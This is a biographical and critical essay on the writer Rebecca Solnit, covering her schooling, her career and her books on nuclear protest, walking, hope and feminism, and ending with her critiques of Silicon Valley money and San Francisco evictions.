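# Rebecca Solnit, Essayist, Activist and Critic of Silicon Valley

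## Education, working life and honors

Rebecca Solnit (born June 24, 1961) is an American essayist, historian and activist who has lived in San Francisco since 1980. She studied English and journalism, and has written more than 25 books, on subjects that include nuclear testing, walking, photography, disasters, feminism and climate change. Readers who follow artificial intelligence are likely to encounter her through "In the Shadow of Silicon Valley", an essay published in the London Review of Books in February 2024. She begins it by describing riding her bicycle beside driverless cars, and accuses the technology industry's billionaires of using their wealth to damage her city.

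### Schooling and first work

Solnit was born in Bridgeport, Connecticut. In a questionnaire for Longreads (2026), she wrote that her family left for New Mexico a month later, then lived in Lima, Peru, and in Cincinnati, and reached the San Francisco Bay Area before she turned five. They settled in Novato, a suburb in Marin County, in 1966, according to an *SF Weekly* profile that her former university excerpted as *Alum Rebecca Solnit* (2017).

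Solnit never went to high school. After two miserable years at an ordinary junior high, she moved to an alternative one that ran through tenth grade, and at 15 she passed the GED, the American high school equivalency test. In an interview for Literary Hub, *Rebecca Solnit on Skipping High School and California Culture*, she called this "one of the great strategic victories of my life". She had goofed off for two years and still passed, so she wondered what everyone else was doing with the other three or four years. She concluded that they were mostly learning to conform. At 16 she enrolled in a community college.

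In a hallway there, Solnit saw a poster for study in Paris with a card to mail in, and she mailed it. Her parents would not cosign a student loan. She saved wages from a clothing store and borrowed from a brother, she recalled in a *Cosmopolitan* piece that San Francisco State University excerpted as *How Alum Rebecca Solnit Became a Writer, Historian, Activist* (2017). At 17 she started at the American College in Paris, now the American University of Paris, and stayed three semesters. Museums were free for anyone under 18, so she could walk into the Louvre to look at a single painting. She told Literary Hub that she had gone to Europe because she yearned for a deep past she could not find in California. When she came home, she had to look for that past in the western landscape, and much of her later work follows from that search.

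She won a scholarship to go back to Paris but had run out of savings. She finished at San Francisco State in a year, taking a degree in English language and literature in 1981, just after her twentieth birthday. By her own account she had learned to read and had not yet learned to write. After a year of going to punk shows she sent off the only graduate application of her life, to the journalism school at the University of California, Berkeley, which gave her a master's degree in 1984. (Her standard author's note calls her a product of California public education "from kindergarten to graduate school", which is true if one leaves out Paris.)

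At Berkeley, Solnit gained practical skills and a strong sense of what a writer owes to her subjects, the public and the historical record. She told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2007 that she drove one news professor nuts by failing, or refusing, to write in a neutral news voice. She got on better with Ben Bagdikian, a newspaperman and critic of the press, who taught that objectivity does not exist but fairness does. She still holds that position, and thinks the most honest thing a writer can do is make her point of view plain. She does not attempt balance when writing about the technology industry.

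As a student, Solnit had a job at the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art that mattered as much as her classes. For two years she researched works by Matisse, Duchamp and others for an anniversary catalog, tracing who had owned each work and where it had hung. She wrote her thesis on the California artist Wallace Berman. She then worked as an editor and art critic, writing a review, often about 800 words long, every other week for a local paper. Her first book, *Secret Exhibition: Six California Artists of the Cold War Era*, grew out of these years. The Jewish Women's Archive dates it to 1990, while other bibliographies give 1991. She has complained that Easterners treated California as a place that had gone "from wilderness to shopping mall in a single bound", and she set out to write the history she had not been able to find.

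Solnit dates her freelance career from 1989, though some accounts give 1988. She could afford to freelance because she lived from 1981 to 2006 in a cheap, rent-controlled studio apartment in a mostly Black neighborhood. The building's manager, James V. Young, a Black veteran of the Second World War, deceived the owners to get her the apartment. In her 2020 memoir, *Recollections of My Nonexistence*, she considers how her arrival affected the neighborhood. A *New Republic* article that San Francisco State excerpted as *In New Memoir, Alum Rebecca Solnit Explores Her Role in Gentrification* (2020) quotes her as saying that she probably contributed to gentrification as "a pale face making the neighborhood more palatable" to other white people. Her cheap rent and her role in gentrification both bear on her later complaint that technology money has made San Francisco unaffordable.

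### Where she publishes

Solnit published only in print until the spring of 2003. Soon after the United States invaded Iraq, she sent an essay against political despair to Tom Engelhardt, who edits the left-wing website TomDispatch. The essay spread widely, and she expanded it into the book *Hope in the Dark* (2004). TomDispatch let her write about events as they happened. She told the Columbia Journalism Review that she had been political since the 1980s, but that writing about a 1951 nuclear test is very different from writing about what happened on the streets last week. The critic Susan Sontag also influenced this change in her writing. The two met in 2003, and Sontag showed her the draft of a speech, which made Solnit realize that she had not been speaking to people as directly as she could.

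Solnit became a contributing editor at *Harper's Magazine* and the first woman to write regularly for its Easy Chair column, which dates from 1851. The magazine published her essay "The Uses of Disaster" on the day in 2005 that Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf coast. She turned the essay into *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009), a book about how people treat one another after catastrophes.

Solnit had written twelve pieces for the London Review of Books by July 2026. The paper has given her room for long reports from San Francisco that combine what she sees in the street with history and political argument. Most of its readers live elsewhere, so she has to explain the city to them. She also writes about other subjects. Her latest piece starts at an exhibition by the artist Virgil Ortiz in Santa Fe and moves to the large part of the present United States that was outside the country in 1776.

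Solnit writes shorter opinion pieces for the *Guardian*, many on climate and on how the press covers politics. In one, she criticized a *New York Times* report on floods in Texas, in which unnamed experts suggested that staff shortages "might have complicated" the forecasters' work with local officials. Solnit pointed out that this did not mean the shortages had done so, a distinction a hurried reader would miss. She also writes about writing for Literary Hub, a website about books, which published *To Break the Story, You Must Break the Status Quo*, adapted from her 2016 commencement address at the Berkeley journalism school. Reporters "break" a story when they get it first, and Solnit wanted them also to break the ready-made stories that people live by without noticing.

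Since 2025 Solnit's main outlet has been her own newsletter, Meditations in an Emergency, whose title she borrowed from the poet Frank O'Hara. She launched it on February 2, 2025, two weeks into Donald Trump's second term. In her first post she explained that the country was going through what she called a coup, and that she wanted to think it through with readers, quickly and in public. She also wanted to spend less time on Facebook because it belonged to "one of the sinister oligarchs of our age". She had been posting essays there for years, sometimes daily. Her recent work returns to the tech oligarchs, billionaire founders and investors whose wealth, as she sees it, gives them political power without accountability.

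Six months later, in *THANK YOU SUPPORTERS! Today This Newsletter Is Six Months Old*, she counted 45 posts and a little over 30,000 subscribers. Everything in the newsletter is free to read, and payment is optional. She noted that in more than forty years of publishing, she had never before been without a gatekeeper. She complained that editors at the big East Coast magazines would commission a piece and then reject it, or cut it into good sentences that no longer connected. She used to joke that one such publication "loved everything about me but my style and my ideology". She exempted the *Guardian* from these complaints, except that it could not print everything she wanted to write.

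She put the newsletter on Ghost, a nonprofit platform, and avoided Substack because of its Silicon Valley investors and its tolerance of white supremacist writers. She is uneasy about newsletters in general because they isolate writers and make readers subscribe to a dozen things at once, and she would like someone to reinvent the magazine as a collective. She also acknowledged that commentary like hers relies on facts that reporters at the large news organizations gather. On most current subjects, including technology, she connects and interprets what others have reported and adds what she has seen herself.

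In the same post she promised to try very hard to stop writing books. She was then finishing *The Beginning Comes After the End*, which came out in 2026. She told Rhian Sasseen in *Books*, an interview for *Kinfolk* magazine, that she had written it fast because it was for this moment. Counts of her books vary, partly because she has edited or co-written several. The Jewish Women's Archive counted twenty in 2023, plus collaborations, while Solnit's website in 2026 gives more than 25. *The Faraway Nearby* (2013) is a memoir, and Penguin Random House lists it as nonfiction, though some reference works call it a novel.

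### Fellowships, prizes and *Infinite City*

Solnit, a freelance writer with no university post, received her first grant from the National Endowment for the Arts, the federal arts agency, which lists it under 1993 in its *Literature Fellowships*. The grant paid for *Savage Dreams* (1994), her book on nuclear testing and the Indian wars in the American West. In a later statement for the agency, she said the book showed her who and where she was, and "what I wanted to do about it". The Guggenheim Foundation gave her a fellowship in general nonfiction in 2000, and the Lannan Foundation gave her its Literary Award for Nonfiction in 2003. Both are connected to *River of Shadows*, her study of the photographer Eadweard Muybridge.

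Solnit received a second fellowship from the arts endowment, worth $25,000, in the 2010 round. Poets & Writers' *ZZ Packer and Rebecca Solnit Among NEA Fellows in Prose* reported nearly a thousand eligible applicants for 42 places. Solnit said that the Bush years had swept her into public obligations and that she missed the meandering style of *A Field Guide to Getting Lost* (2005), which she had written with no contract or deadline. She applied to work that way again.

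Creative Capital, a nonprofit that funds artists' projects, chose Solnit in 2009 for *Infinite City: A San Francisco Atlas*. Creative Capital describes the project as a book, published by the University of California Press in 2010, along with a set of large single-sheet maps and public events around the city. Solnit made the book's 22 maps with artists, cartographers and other writers, and most of them show two unlike subjects together. "Monarchs and Queens" shows butterfly habitats and the sites of gay and lesbian public life. "Cinema City" maps Muybridge's experiments of the 1870s, the places where Alfred Hitchcock filmed *Vertigo*, and the 71 movie houses open in the year it premiered.

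Several of the maps cover subjects she returns to in her writing about the technology industry. SFMOMA, the museum where she had worked as a student, handed out seven of them free and described each in its program (SFMOMA 2010). "Right Wing of the Dove" charts military bases and the partnerships between the armed forces and local companies in a region with a reputation as a liberal haven. "We are the brain of the war machine, or perhaps its imagination," Solnit wrote of the Bay Area. "Poison/Palate" pairs the region's finest food producers with its worst toxic polluters, contrasting the vineyards of Napa with Silicon Valley. "Lost World" shows a few blocks south of Market Street in 1960, with the names and outlines of cheap hotels, factories and shops that redevelopment later cleared away. The museum stands in that district, and one of the events was called "When SFMOMA Was a Pawn Shop".

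In 2011, a reviewer for the Los Angeles Times' *Book Review* interpreted the atlas as a study of how a place becomes part of the people who live there. Solnit told National Geographic that she wanted readers to enjoy the maps, then ask what else a map could do and try it on their own towns. She later made atlases of New Orleans (2013) and New York (2016) with collaborators.

Solnit won her larger prizes after 2016, when her political essays had found a wide audience. *Call Them by Their True Names*, a collection about politics, racism and climate change in the first Trump years, won the 2018 Kirkus Prize for nonfiction, worth $50,000, and was longlisted for the National Book Award, as the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. Kirkus Reviews highlighted her distinction between hope and optimism. She argues that optimism and pessimism are both "false certainties" because people who are sure of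 the outcome can stay home, while hope means acting on the belief that the future is undecided. San Francisco State also named her its alumna of the year in 2018.

In 2019 she received a Windham-Campbell Prize in nonfiction. Her British publisher, Canongate, explained in *Rebecca Solnit wins $165,000 Windham-Campbell Prize* (2019) that the money is meant to free writers to concentrate on their work. The prize citation honored the range of her essays across politics, history, literature, art and feminism. Solnit, who heard the news in Bogotá, credited the award to the generosity of gay men in San Francisco and the resources of libraries and archives.

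Solnit won the 2021 Paul Engle Prize, which the Iowa City UNESCO City of Literature gives to writers who also take an active part in the issues of their day. The prize recognized her activism and her books on feminism, the environment and social change. Because of the pandemic, she did not collect it until September 2022. *Orwell's Roses*, her book on George Orwell and his garden, was shortlisted for the Orwell Prize for Political Writing in 2022. In 2024 she worked on an essay about her refugee grandmother during a residency at Mesa Refuge, a writers' retreat in California. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her a member in literature in 2025.

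Critics have been more divided than prize juries about Solnit's work. Dwight Garner, a book critic at *The New York Times*, called her "the kind of rugged, off-road public intellectual America doesn't produce often enough". He also found that her prose at its worst can be "dithering and self-serious", like Joan Didion's without the concision or the wit. At its best, he thought, she can turn the process of reaching a coherent view into "compelling moral drama". Both the praise and the complaint concern her habit of writing out how she came to think something, detours included, which she does deliberately. In the introduction to *Storming the Gates of Paradise* (2007), she compared the straight line of conventional narrative to an elevated freeway, on which a traveler meets nobody by chance. When Longreads asked what she was really good at, she included "longer sentences" along with fact-checking,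 birthday cakes and long walks.

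## Books on protest, walking, hope and feminism

### Savage Dreams

In the late 1980s Solnit began joining the spring protests at the Nevada Test Site, in the desert northwest of Las Vegas, where the United States had been exploding nuclear weapons since 1951. Demonstrators camped on public land, walked across the site's boundary and waited for the police to arrest them. The protests became the subject of *Savage Dreams* (1994), her first book about the West as a place people were still fighting over.

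The nuclear test site in Nevada lies in the homeland of the Western Shoshone, who signed a treaty in 1863 that let settlers cross and use their territory but did not give it up. In the early 1990s Solnit worked with the Western Shoshone Defense Project, which backed two ranching sisters, Mary and Carrie Dann, against federal officials who wanted to impound their livestock for grazing without a permit. Solnit had come to Nevada to help prevent a nuclear war, but her Shoshone allies saw the tests as a war already under way on their land, and she came to agree.

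*Savage Dreams* compares the Nevada nuclear test site with Yosemite National Park. According to the University of California Press summary, a war against Yosemite's Native inhabitants began in 1851, and the bombing began a century later and 150 miles away. The title refers partly to James Savage, the trader who led a volunteer battalion into the valley to drive its people out. Painters and photographers then made Yosemite famous as untouched wilderness, usually leaving people out of their pictures. Officials called the Nevada desert empty too, and concluded that they could bomb it. Solnit argues that Americans had to forget that people lived in both places. She thinks a country that keeps a few beautiful valleys as its Eden finds it easier to write off the rest of its land.

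Publishers Weekly's review of *Savage Dreams* (1994) praised the book's "powerful images of destruction and conquest". The reviewer for *Environmental History Review* liked that Solnit could see the nuclear explosions as beautiful as well as terrible, and James Savage as more than a butcher. Some reviewers of her later feminist books wished she were still as willing to complicate her own side of an argument.

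### Wanderlust

*Wanderlust: A History of Walking* (2000) also goes back to the protests in Nevada, which consisted mostly of walking in a procession that became a crime once it crossed the fence. Solnit wanted to know how such an ordinary act had come to mean so many things, and her history covers pilgrims, philosophers, mountaineers, poets, prostitutes and revolutionary crowds.

Solnit treats walking as a way of thinking because it occupies the body just enough to free the mind, and the passing landscape gives the mind material. She suspects that the mind, like the feet, works at about three miles an hour. She draws on her own experience and on what walkers such as Rousseau and Kierkegaard wrote about themselves, so her account is better as description than as psychology. She also knew that ideas reached while walking can do harm. A chapter of *Savage Dreams* concerns the physicist Lise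 Meitner, who worked out on a winter walk in Sweden in 1938 that a uranium nucleus could split.

The political half of the book is about who may use the street. Solnit argues that citizens who never share a street with strangers will find it hard to act together when they need to, and that a right of assembly means little in a suburb with no sidewalks or a mall whose owner can throw people out. She describes the mothers of Argentina's disappeared, who walked around the main square of Buenos Aires under a military dictatorship, and the East German crowds of 1989. She also gives a chapter to women and how harassment and the fear of rape have kept them from walking alone at night. When she later complains that digital technology draws people off the streets, she is thinking of the loss of shared street life. She is still known for writing about walking, and a quarter of a century after the book,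 Sasseen put it first in a list of Solnit's subjects.

### Hope in the Dark

*Savage Dreams*, Solnit's antinuclear book, helped her find her next editor, Tom Engelhardt of TomDispatch. After the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 despite enormous protest marches, Engelhardt wrote, the antiwar movement "packed its bags and went home in despair". Solnit emailed him to offer her essay. He had a rule against taking submissions, but he recognized her name because a friend had recently told him not to miss *Savage Dreams*. The essay went online on May 19, 2003, according to a later essay of hers that Guernica republished.

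*Acts of Hope* begins with January 18, 1915. The First World War was killing people by the hundreds of thousands, and Virginia Woolf wrote in her diary that the future was dark, and that this was the best thing it could be. Solnit takes "dark" to mean unknowable rather than terrible, and her argument starts from that uncertainty.

People who despair tend to assume that whatever is powerful now will keep getting more powerful. In *The Most Important Thing We Can Do to Fight Climate Change Is Try*, Solnit (2015) gives two cases in which that assumption failed, showing that trends are a poor guide to the future. Forecasters extended the birthrates of the 1960s and predicted a population bomb, but birthrates then fell so far that Germany and Japan now worry about having too few people. In 2003 George W. Bush's opponents imagined that his side would only grow more powerful, and hardly anyone could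 have pictured Barack Obama's victory five years later.

*Hope in the Dark* (Solnit, 2004) argues that the past is a better guide because it is full of victories that almost nobody expected. A month before the Berlin Wall fell, hardly anyone thought the Soviet bloc would collapse. East Timor won its freedom from Indonesia after its cause had looked hopeless for decades, and people abroad who had campaigned for it then forgot that they had helped to win. Solnit thinks this forgetting does real damage because activists who cannot remember their victories conclude that nobody ever wins.

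Influence can also spread in ways that no one can plan. In *A Hopeful Manifesto for the Defeated Activist* (2016), an excerpt from her foreword to a new edition, Solnit recalls that a comic book about Martin Luther King circulated in Arabic in Egypt shortly before the 2011 uprising. King had learned from Gandhi, and Gandhi from Tolstoy and the British suffragists, and none of them could have known they were preparing people for Tahrir Square.

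If nobody knows the outcome, and people without much power have often changed it, then nobody can justify staying home by saying that the effort is bound to fail. This is why Solnit distinguishes hope from both optimism and despair. She also criticizes her own side, writing that some activists like despair because they need only be "beautiful losers" if they are doomed.

Solnit's reasoning is sound but limited. Uncertainty also means that things may turn out badly, as she concedes when she mentions the civil war in Syria and the counterrevolution in Egypt. To show that a particular campaign is worth the trouble, she would also need some idea of how often such campaigns succeed. Instead she collects victories, and says openly that she wants a "litany" of them, which can't show how often campaigns fail. Her better defense is that helping some people is worthwhile even when helping everyone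 is unlikely. After Hurricane Katrina, hundreds of people towed boats toward flooded New Orleans, and not one of them said, "I can't rescue everyone, therefore it's futile".

In her foreword, Solnit acknowledges bad news, including inequality, climate change and the rise of Silicon Valley. She writes that Silicon Valley companies had built means of surveillance that the Cold War FBI "could not have dreamed of". She also lists the movements that were resisting these things.

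The Katrina boats come from Solnit's research for *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009), which supported her argument with evidence about human nature. She went through a century of testimony from disasters, including the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, the London Blitz, the Mexico City earthquake of 1985 and Katrina. Most survivors were calm and generous, and they set up kitchens, shelters and rescue parties without waiting for orders. Officials had often expected panic and looting. Disaster sociologists had reported much the same pattern for decades. The worst behavior often came from the authorities and from armed residents who had convinced themselves that a mob was coming. The joy in many survivors' accounts surprised Solnit most. People who had lost their homes remembered feeling useful and close to their neighbors, and she concluded that ordinary life leaves a desire for this unmet.

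The evidence is good on how people behave in the first days after a disaster, but weaker on what lasts. The historian Hannah Proctor raised this problem in *Hannah Proctor and Astra Taylor*, a 2024 conversation for the *Yale Review*. She had caught herself romanticizing groups like those that formed after Katrina, and warned that activists without medical training "are no substitute for a healthcare system". Solnit says something similar in her foreword, that rescuing people from a flood does not replace the larger work of preventing one.

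Climate change is a harder case for her idea of hope, because some of the future is already settled. *Not Too Late* (2023), which she edited with the climate organizer Thelma Young Lutunatabua, collects pieces by scientists and activists from around the world. In an interview about the book with the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, Solnit said she liked Buddhism for encouraging people to live with uncertainty. She has since explained that seas would keep rising and ice would keep melting even if everyone stopped burning fossil fuels tomorrow. How much else people lose still depends on what they do. She points out that the technology exists and that most people want action, so she considers the remaining obstacles political. For her, hope about the climate means limiting the damage, and it can include grief.

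### Comfort or guidance

Many readers turn to these books for comfort. In *What are the Grounds for Hope in a World of Wrecks?*, the development writer Duncan Green (2024) said he had read *Hope in the Dark* over Christmas as an antidote to the daily news. After Donald Trump's first election, Paste's *Thirteen Years On, Rebecca Solnit's Hope in the Dark Offers a Vision* recommended it as an atlas for resistance.

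In *Comfort food for Guardian readers*, a review of Solnit's 2026 book for the *Morning Star*, a British socialist newspaper, Marjorie Mayo agrees with nearly everything Solnit wants but objects that she never explains how to get it. Mayo writes that a Marxist would start with the class interests behind the far right and work out from there which groups could form an alliance against it. She reads Solnit as trusting good ideas to win despite the structures that stand against them. Mayo thinks the book's comfort is a problem because readers finish it encouraged but with no better idea of whom to organize or what to demand.

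A second objection comes from climate writers. Resilience (2025) summarized Roy Scranton's case that optimism distorts reality and makes people complacent. Solnit can reply that she rejects optimism too, but her definition of hope does not answer Mayo's call for strategy.

Solnit replied most fully to this kind of criticism in *Hope Is Not Naive*, an April 2026 interview with Kelly Hayes. "I think of a lot of my writing as equipment," she said, describing it as a picture of how change works that other people can use. She argued that critics who call a movement a failure look only at its stated aim and overlook its indirect consequences. The Standing Rock protests of 2016 were meant to stop an oil pipeline, but by her account they also inspired Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to run for Congress and changed how many young Native people saw themselves.

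This answers the charge of mere comfort better than it answers Mayo's criticism. An organizer who expects indirect results will not give up on a campaign too early. But if any good thing that happens later can count in a movement's favor, it is hard to tell when a movement has failed, or to learn from the failure. Solnit does name opponents, above all the fossil fuel industry and the politicians it supports, but she leaves the choice of tactics to others. That is reasonable for an essayist, though Mayo is right that it leaves most of the work undone.

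### Men Explain Things to Me

Solnit's most famous essay, "Men Explain Things to Me" (2008), began as a dinner-table joke. In a 2012 introduction to the essay, she recalled that she had joked for years about writing something with that title. One evening her houseguest, the activist Marina Sitrin, told her she had to write it because young women like Sitrin's sister needed to know that being belittled was not their own fault.

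The story behind the joke took place at a party above Aspen, Colorado. Solnit and her friend Sallie were about to leave when the host, a rich and imposing older man, asked them to stay and talk. He invited her to describe her books "in the way you encourage your friend's seven-year-old to describe flute practice", a line quoted in Public Books' *Some Men Do*. When she named her latest, on the photographer Eadweard Muybridge, he cut her off to ask whether she had heard about the very important Muybridge book that had come out that year, and lectured her about it. For a moment Solnit was ready to believe that someone else had published a book on the same subject and she had somehow missed it. Sallie had to tell him several times that the book was Solnit's, and it turned out that he had read only a review of it.

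That moment of doubt matters more to her argument than the man's rudeness. She grants that women can be bores and that plenty of men are not, and she qualifies her generalization with "Some men." She argues that men more often learn to be overconfident, while women learn to distrust what they know. She then recalls a physicist who told her, as a funny story, about a neighbor's wife who ran out of her house naked at night, screaming that her husband was trying to kill her. Solnit asked how he knew that the husband wasn't. He explained that they were respectable middle-class people, so the woman must be crazy.

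Both stories are about whether women are believed. Mother Jones' *The Problem With Men Explaining Things* (2012) introduced the essay with Solnit's point that women are told they "are not reliable witnesses to their own lives". When nobody believes a woman, the result can range from losing an argument about a book to being killed by her husband. In *Men Still Explain Things to Me*, Solnit (2012) added that domestic violence accounted for 30 percent of killings of women in the United States and caused about two million injuries a year. These figures show how common the violence is, but they cannot show that condescension leads to it. Solnit argues only that both are easier where people discount what women say.

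Other writers soon called the host's behavior "mansplaining." People often credit Solnit with coining the word, but she did not, and it does not appear in the essay. She has said that she has doubts about it because it suggests that explaining is a flaw built into men, a claim she had used the phrase "Some men" to avoid. YES! Magazine's *The Antidote to Mansplaining* (2014) called the word "cultural bubblegum" compared with her actual work.

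The essay became the title piece of a 2014 collection, which was translated into more than ten languages. The reviewer for Public Books opened by describing a man who had explained to her who C. S. Lewis was. Many readers also responded with their own examples.

Some critics distrust that kind of recognition. The *New Republic* reviewer of her memoir, *Recollections of My Nonexistence*, found it hard to disagree with anything in the book and wondered if that was a shortcoming. The reviewer quoted Viviane Fairbank of *The Walrus*, who called Solnit's work "pop feminism" that sticks to "topics we can safely agree on" and never gets beyond anecdote. The remark about anecdotes is unfair, since Solnit cites homicide figures. Fairbank is more persuasive about safety, because Solnit seldom takes up the questions on which feminists disagree. The *New Republic* reviewer also noticed that she never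 asks whether the gay men who befriended her could be misogynists too.

### The books of 2025 and 2026

*No Straight Road Takes You There* (2025) collects essays on change that is slow and roundabout. The title restates a point from Solnit's foreword to *Hope in the Dark*, that the way forward "is almost never a straight line", and the book refines that earlier argument more than it adds to it. Hannah Ewens, who interviewed Solnit for the *Independent*, found the book cheerful and said it returned to Solnit's favorite themes.

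*The Beginning Comes After the End* (2026) is a 147-page sequel to *Hope in the Dark*. In 2004 Solnit had to persuade activists that they could win. By 2026 they had won a good deal, but Trump and his allies were taking some of it back. In 2022, for example, the Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion. Solnit argues that a backlash is evidence of success. She told Hayes that the right is telling progressives that they are powerful, that they have changed everything and that all their causes are connected, but also that it hates the result and wants it undone. She thinks progressives hear only that the right hates what they have done and wants to undo it.

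She argues that people need what scientists call a baseline, a record of how things stood at the start, to see any of this. Her example is Japan, where people have recorded the cherry trees' bloom dates for about a thousand years, so anyone can now see that the trees are blooming earlier. Few people keep such a record of politics. Solnit told Hayes that people who say feminism failed have no idea how bleak women's position was in the world she was born into. She told Sasseen that people without a baseline live in a "boundless present" and assume that whatever is happening now, good or bad, is permanent.

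She also tries to show that one movement's victory prepares another's. She attributes conservatives' hatred of same-sex marriage to the decades feminists had already spent turning marriage from a hierarchy into an agreement between equals. Marital rape did not become a crime in every American state until 1993. Once marriage no longer required one spouse to be subordinate to the other, it could also be between two men or two women. The idea, which also appears in her 2014 collection, is one of her best because it explains both the opponents' anger and the campaign's success.

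Solnit is less careful about biology. She draws on the ecologist Suzanne Simard, who describes forests as communities in which trees exchange resources through underground fungi, and she told Hayes that nature is "a lot more socialist than it is capitalist". Other ecologists dispute how much trees share. In the same interview, Solnit complained that people had long called male supremacy natural, so she had reason to be wary of reading her own politics into nature.

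Reviewers mostly liked the book but had reservations about how much of it was new. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Beginning Comes After the End*, called it "ardent yet repetitive". Chitra Ramaswamy's *The Beginning Comes After the End* (2026) welcomed it as a return to the case Solnit had made 22 years earlier for hope as active resistance. Katherine Cooper's *Rebecca Solnit's radical optimism* prescribed a daily dose, though Solnit has said for two decades that by hope she does not mean optimism.

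Interviewers asked Solnit what people should do now. Longreads' *Rebecca Solnit Says the Left's Next Hero Is Already Here* (2026) reports that David Marchese of *The New York Times* suggested the public was eager for a single figure to set against Trump, and offered Zohran Mamdani and Gavin Newsom as candidates. Solnit is wary of stories with one hero. "What if changing the world looked more like care than like war?" she asked in that interview. She later told Hayes that changing the world is often like planting a forest, which takes far longer than cutting one down.

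She also told Hayes about the science fiction she had read as a child, in an older brother's books. The characters traveled between the stars in spaceships, but the men and women behaved as they did in the 1950s. Some of those writers, she said, found it easier to imagine living on Mars than to imagine women as equals, and she thought this was why people like Elon Musk were such fans.

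## How she came to write about Silicon Valley

Solnit was writing about the computer industry before most Americans had used the internet. Her essay on Silicon Valley, "The Garden of Merging Paths", came out in 1995 in *Resisting the Virtual Life*, an anthology from City Lights, the San Francisco bookstore and publisher. Announcing the book, its co-editor James Brook (1995) promised readers "strategies of resistance to the global rewiring of body and psyche". Solnit was then known for writing about western landscapes, and Silicon Valley was one of them, covered within living memory in plum and apricot orchards.

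### Hollow City

In the late 1990s, investors were pouring money into internet start-ups, and the people those companies hired wanted to live in San Francisco, where Solnit lived. She wrote an essay for Harvard Design Magazine in 1998, then expanded it with the photographer Susan Schwartzenberg into *Hollow City* (2000). The book is about how evictions and rising rents forced out residents, shops and institutions. According to Publishers Weekly's review, rents rose 37 percent between 1996 and 1997, and landlords were carrying out about five evictions a day.

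Solnit worried most about people who had given their lives to "unlucrative pursuits such as art, activism, social experimentation". She quoted a local curator, Larry Rinder, who predicted that by 2020 San Francisco would be "a city of presentation without creation", with small arts groups surviving only if they catered to tourists. She compared the boom with the urban renewal of the 1950s, when redevelopment wiped out much of the Black neighborhood in the Fillmore district, but the boom was driving artists out of the whole city. She also wondered whether artists cause their own displacement by making cheap districts attractive to richer people.

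Elizabeth W. Morris, in her *Book review of Hollow City*, pointed to a second, older cause. Silicon Valley had never housed enough of its own workers, and the unmet demand spilled over into San Francisco, a problem that continued after the boom.

The libertarian magazine Reason reviewed the book with some warmth in *San Francisco Bleat*, since the reviewer's own bohemian friends were leaving the city too. But the reviewer concluded that "everyone is culpable and no one is to blame", because earlier newcomers had made the San Francisco that Solnit was mourning, and found no workable remedy in the book. Solnit dreaded a city that existed only to sell pet food online, but Pets.com went out of business before the book reached the stores.

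Solnit misjudged how long the boom would last, and she later acknowledged that San Francisco was calm for several years after the crash. But the money came back, and she was right about where the city was heading. In Gazetteer SF's *Memories of overdevelopment* (2026), an art critic looked back at the book after 25 years and judged that Rinder's prediction had largely come true, though the pandemic had contributed. Solnit had estimated that the Bay Area received 35 percent of the country's venture capital in 2000, and the critic put the current share at nearly half.

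### River of Shadows

Solnit's next book on the subject, *River of Shadows* (2003), is a study of Eadweard Muybridge and a history of how California came to produce such an industry. The man in Aspen later lectured her about this book.

In 1872 the railroad magnate Leland Stanford hired Muybridge, an English photographer, to find out whether a trotting or galloping horse ever has all four feet off the ground. A horse's legs move too fast for anyone to tell by watching. Muybridge spent years improving his shutters and his chemistry to solve the problem. In 1878, at Stanford's farm in Palo Alto, he lined up a row of cameras that fired one after another as the horse went past, and the pictures showed all four feet in the air. He then found a way to project such sequences from a spinning disk, so that the horse appeared to move.

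Solnit places this among the inventions that people of the time credited with "annihilating time and space". When Muybridge was born in 1830, the horse was the fastest transport and the pigeon the fastest messenger. By the end of the 1870s there were railroads, telegraphs, photographs and telephones, and people no longer had to live entirely in the present or the place where they were. She thinks most new technology aims to annihilate time and space. She writes that technology treats "the very terms of our bodily existence as burdensome", in a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *The Annihilation of Space and Time* (2016). Her later objections to smartphones begin with this idea.

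She then connects the experiments to California's two most famous industries. Muybridge's sequences led to motion pictures, and so to Hollywood. Stanford, who believed in combining science with business, founded the university that later produced Silicon Valley. Kirkus Reviews quoted her conclusion that the two industries moved people "from a world of places and materials to a world of representations and information".

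Muybridge's connection to Hollywood is stronger than his connection to Silicon Valley, because other inventors saw his pictures and built on them. The Silicon Valley connection depends on the character of one rich man, Stanford, who founded his university in memory of a son who died in 1884 and would presumably have done so without Muybridge's racehorse experiments. Solnit calls the experiments a "creation story", which is fair, but in 2014 she gave a better causal account, based on military money. Hewlett-Packard, the valley's first major firm, was a military contractor, and the armed forces paid for much of the research behind the internet. A reviewer on a Brown University computer science website admired *River of Shadows* but pointed out that she also overreached in attributing the decline of academic painting to the new view of time. The microscope had expanded people's view of space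 centuries earlier without any such effect.

Specialists still took the book seriously. The Society for the History of Technology gave it the 2004 Sally Hacker Prize for scholarship that reaches a broad audience. It also won the National Book Critics Circle award in criticism and the Mark Lynton History Prize, which Columbia University and the Nieman Foundation at Harvard announced that March. An event notice, Upcoming's *Other Loves*, also lists a 2004 Rave Award from *Wired*, a magazine that had promoted the industry through the boom. Solnit had thus been known as a historian of technology for about ten years when she began attacking the Google bus.

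### Google Invades

In 2011 Solnit sold her apartment to a Google engineer. She meant to rent and then buy, and she assumed that her finances and her long standing in the city would be enough. She described the search in *Google Invades* (2013), an essay for the London Review of Books. To get any reply from a landlord, she had to answer a listing within hours. At open houses she found dozens of people who looked like students, carrying checkbooks and folders of documents, and some applicants offered a year's rent in advance. She eventually found a place by word of mouth.

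Many of the listings mentioned how close the apartment was to a Google bus stop. "Google bus" was San Francisco shorthand for any private coach that carried technology workers to offices in Silicon Valley. The coaches were white and nearly unmarked, with tinted windows, and they picked people up at public bus stops while city buses waited behind them. Solnit sometimes thought of them as "the spaceships on which our alien overlords have landed". At other times they reminded her of the company buses that take coal miners to the pit, because many passengers had already opened their laptops and started work.

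Solnit's account of the evictions explains how tenants could be forced out despite rent control. Rent control limits what a landlord can charge a tenant who stays, but not what the landlord can charge the next one. During a boom the gap between those two rents widens every year, so landlords have more to gain from getting a tenant out. An owner could evict a tenant by moving in, or use a California law called the Ellis Act to evict everyone in a building and take it off the rental market, often to sell the apartments one by one. Solnit wrote about a poet who was losing his home after 35 years, and about a couple, both Google attorneys, who moved into separate units to make the most of their right to evict as owners.

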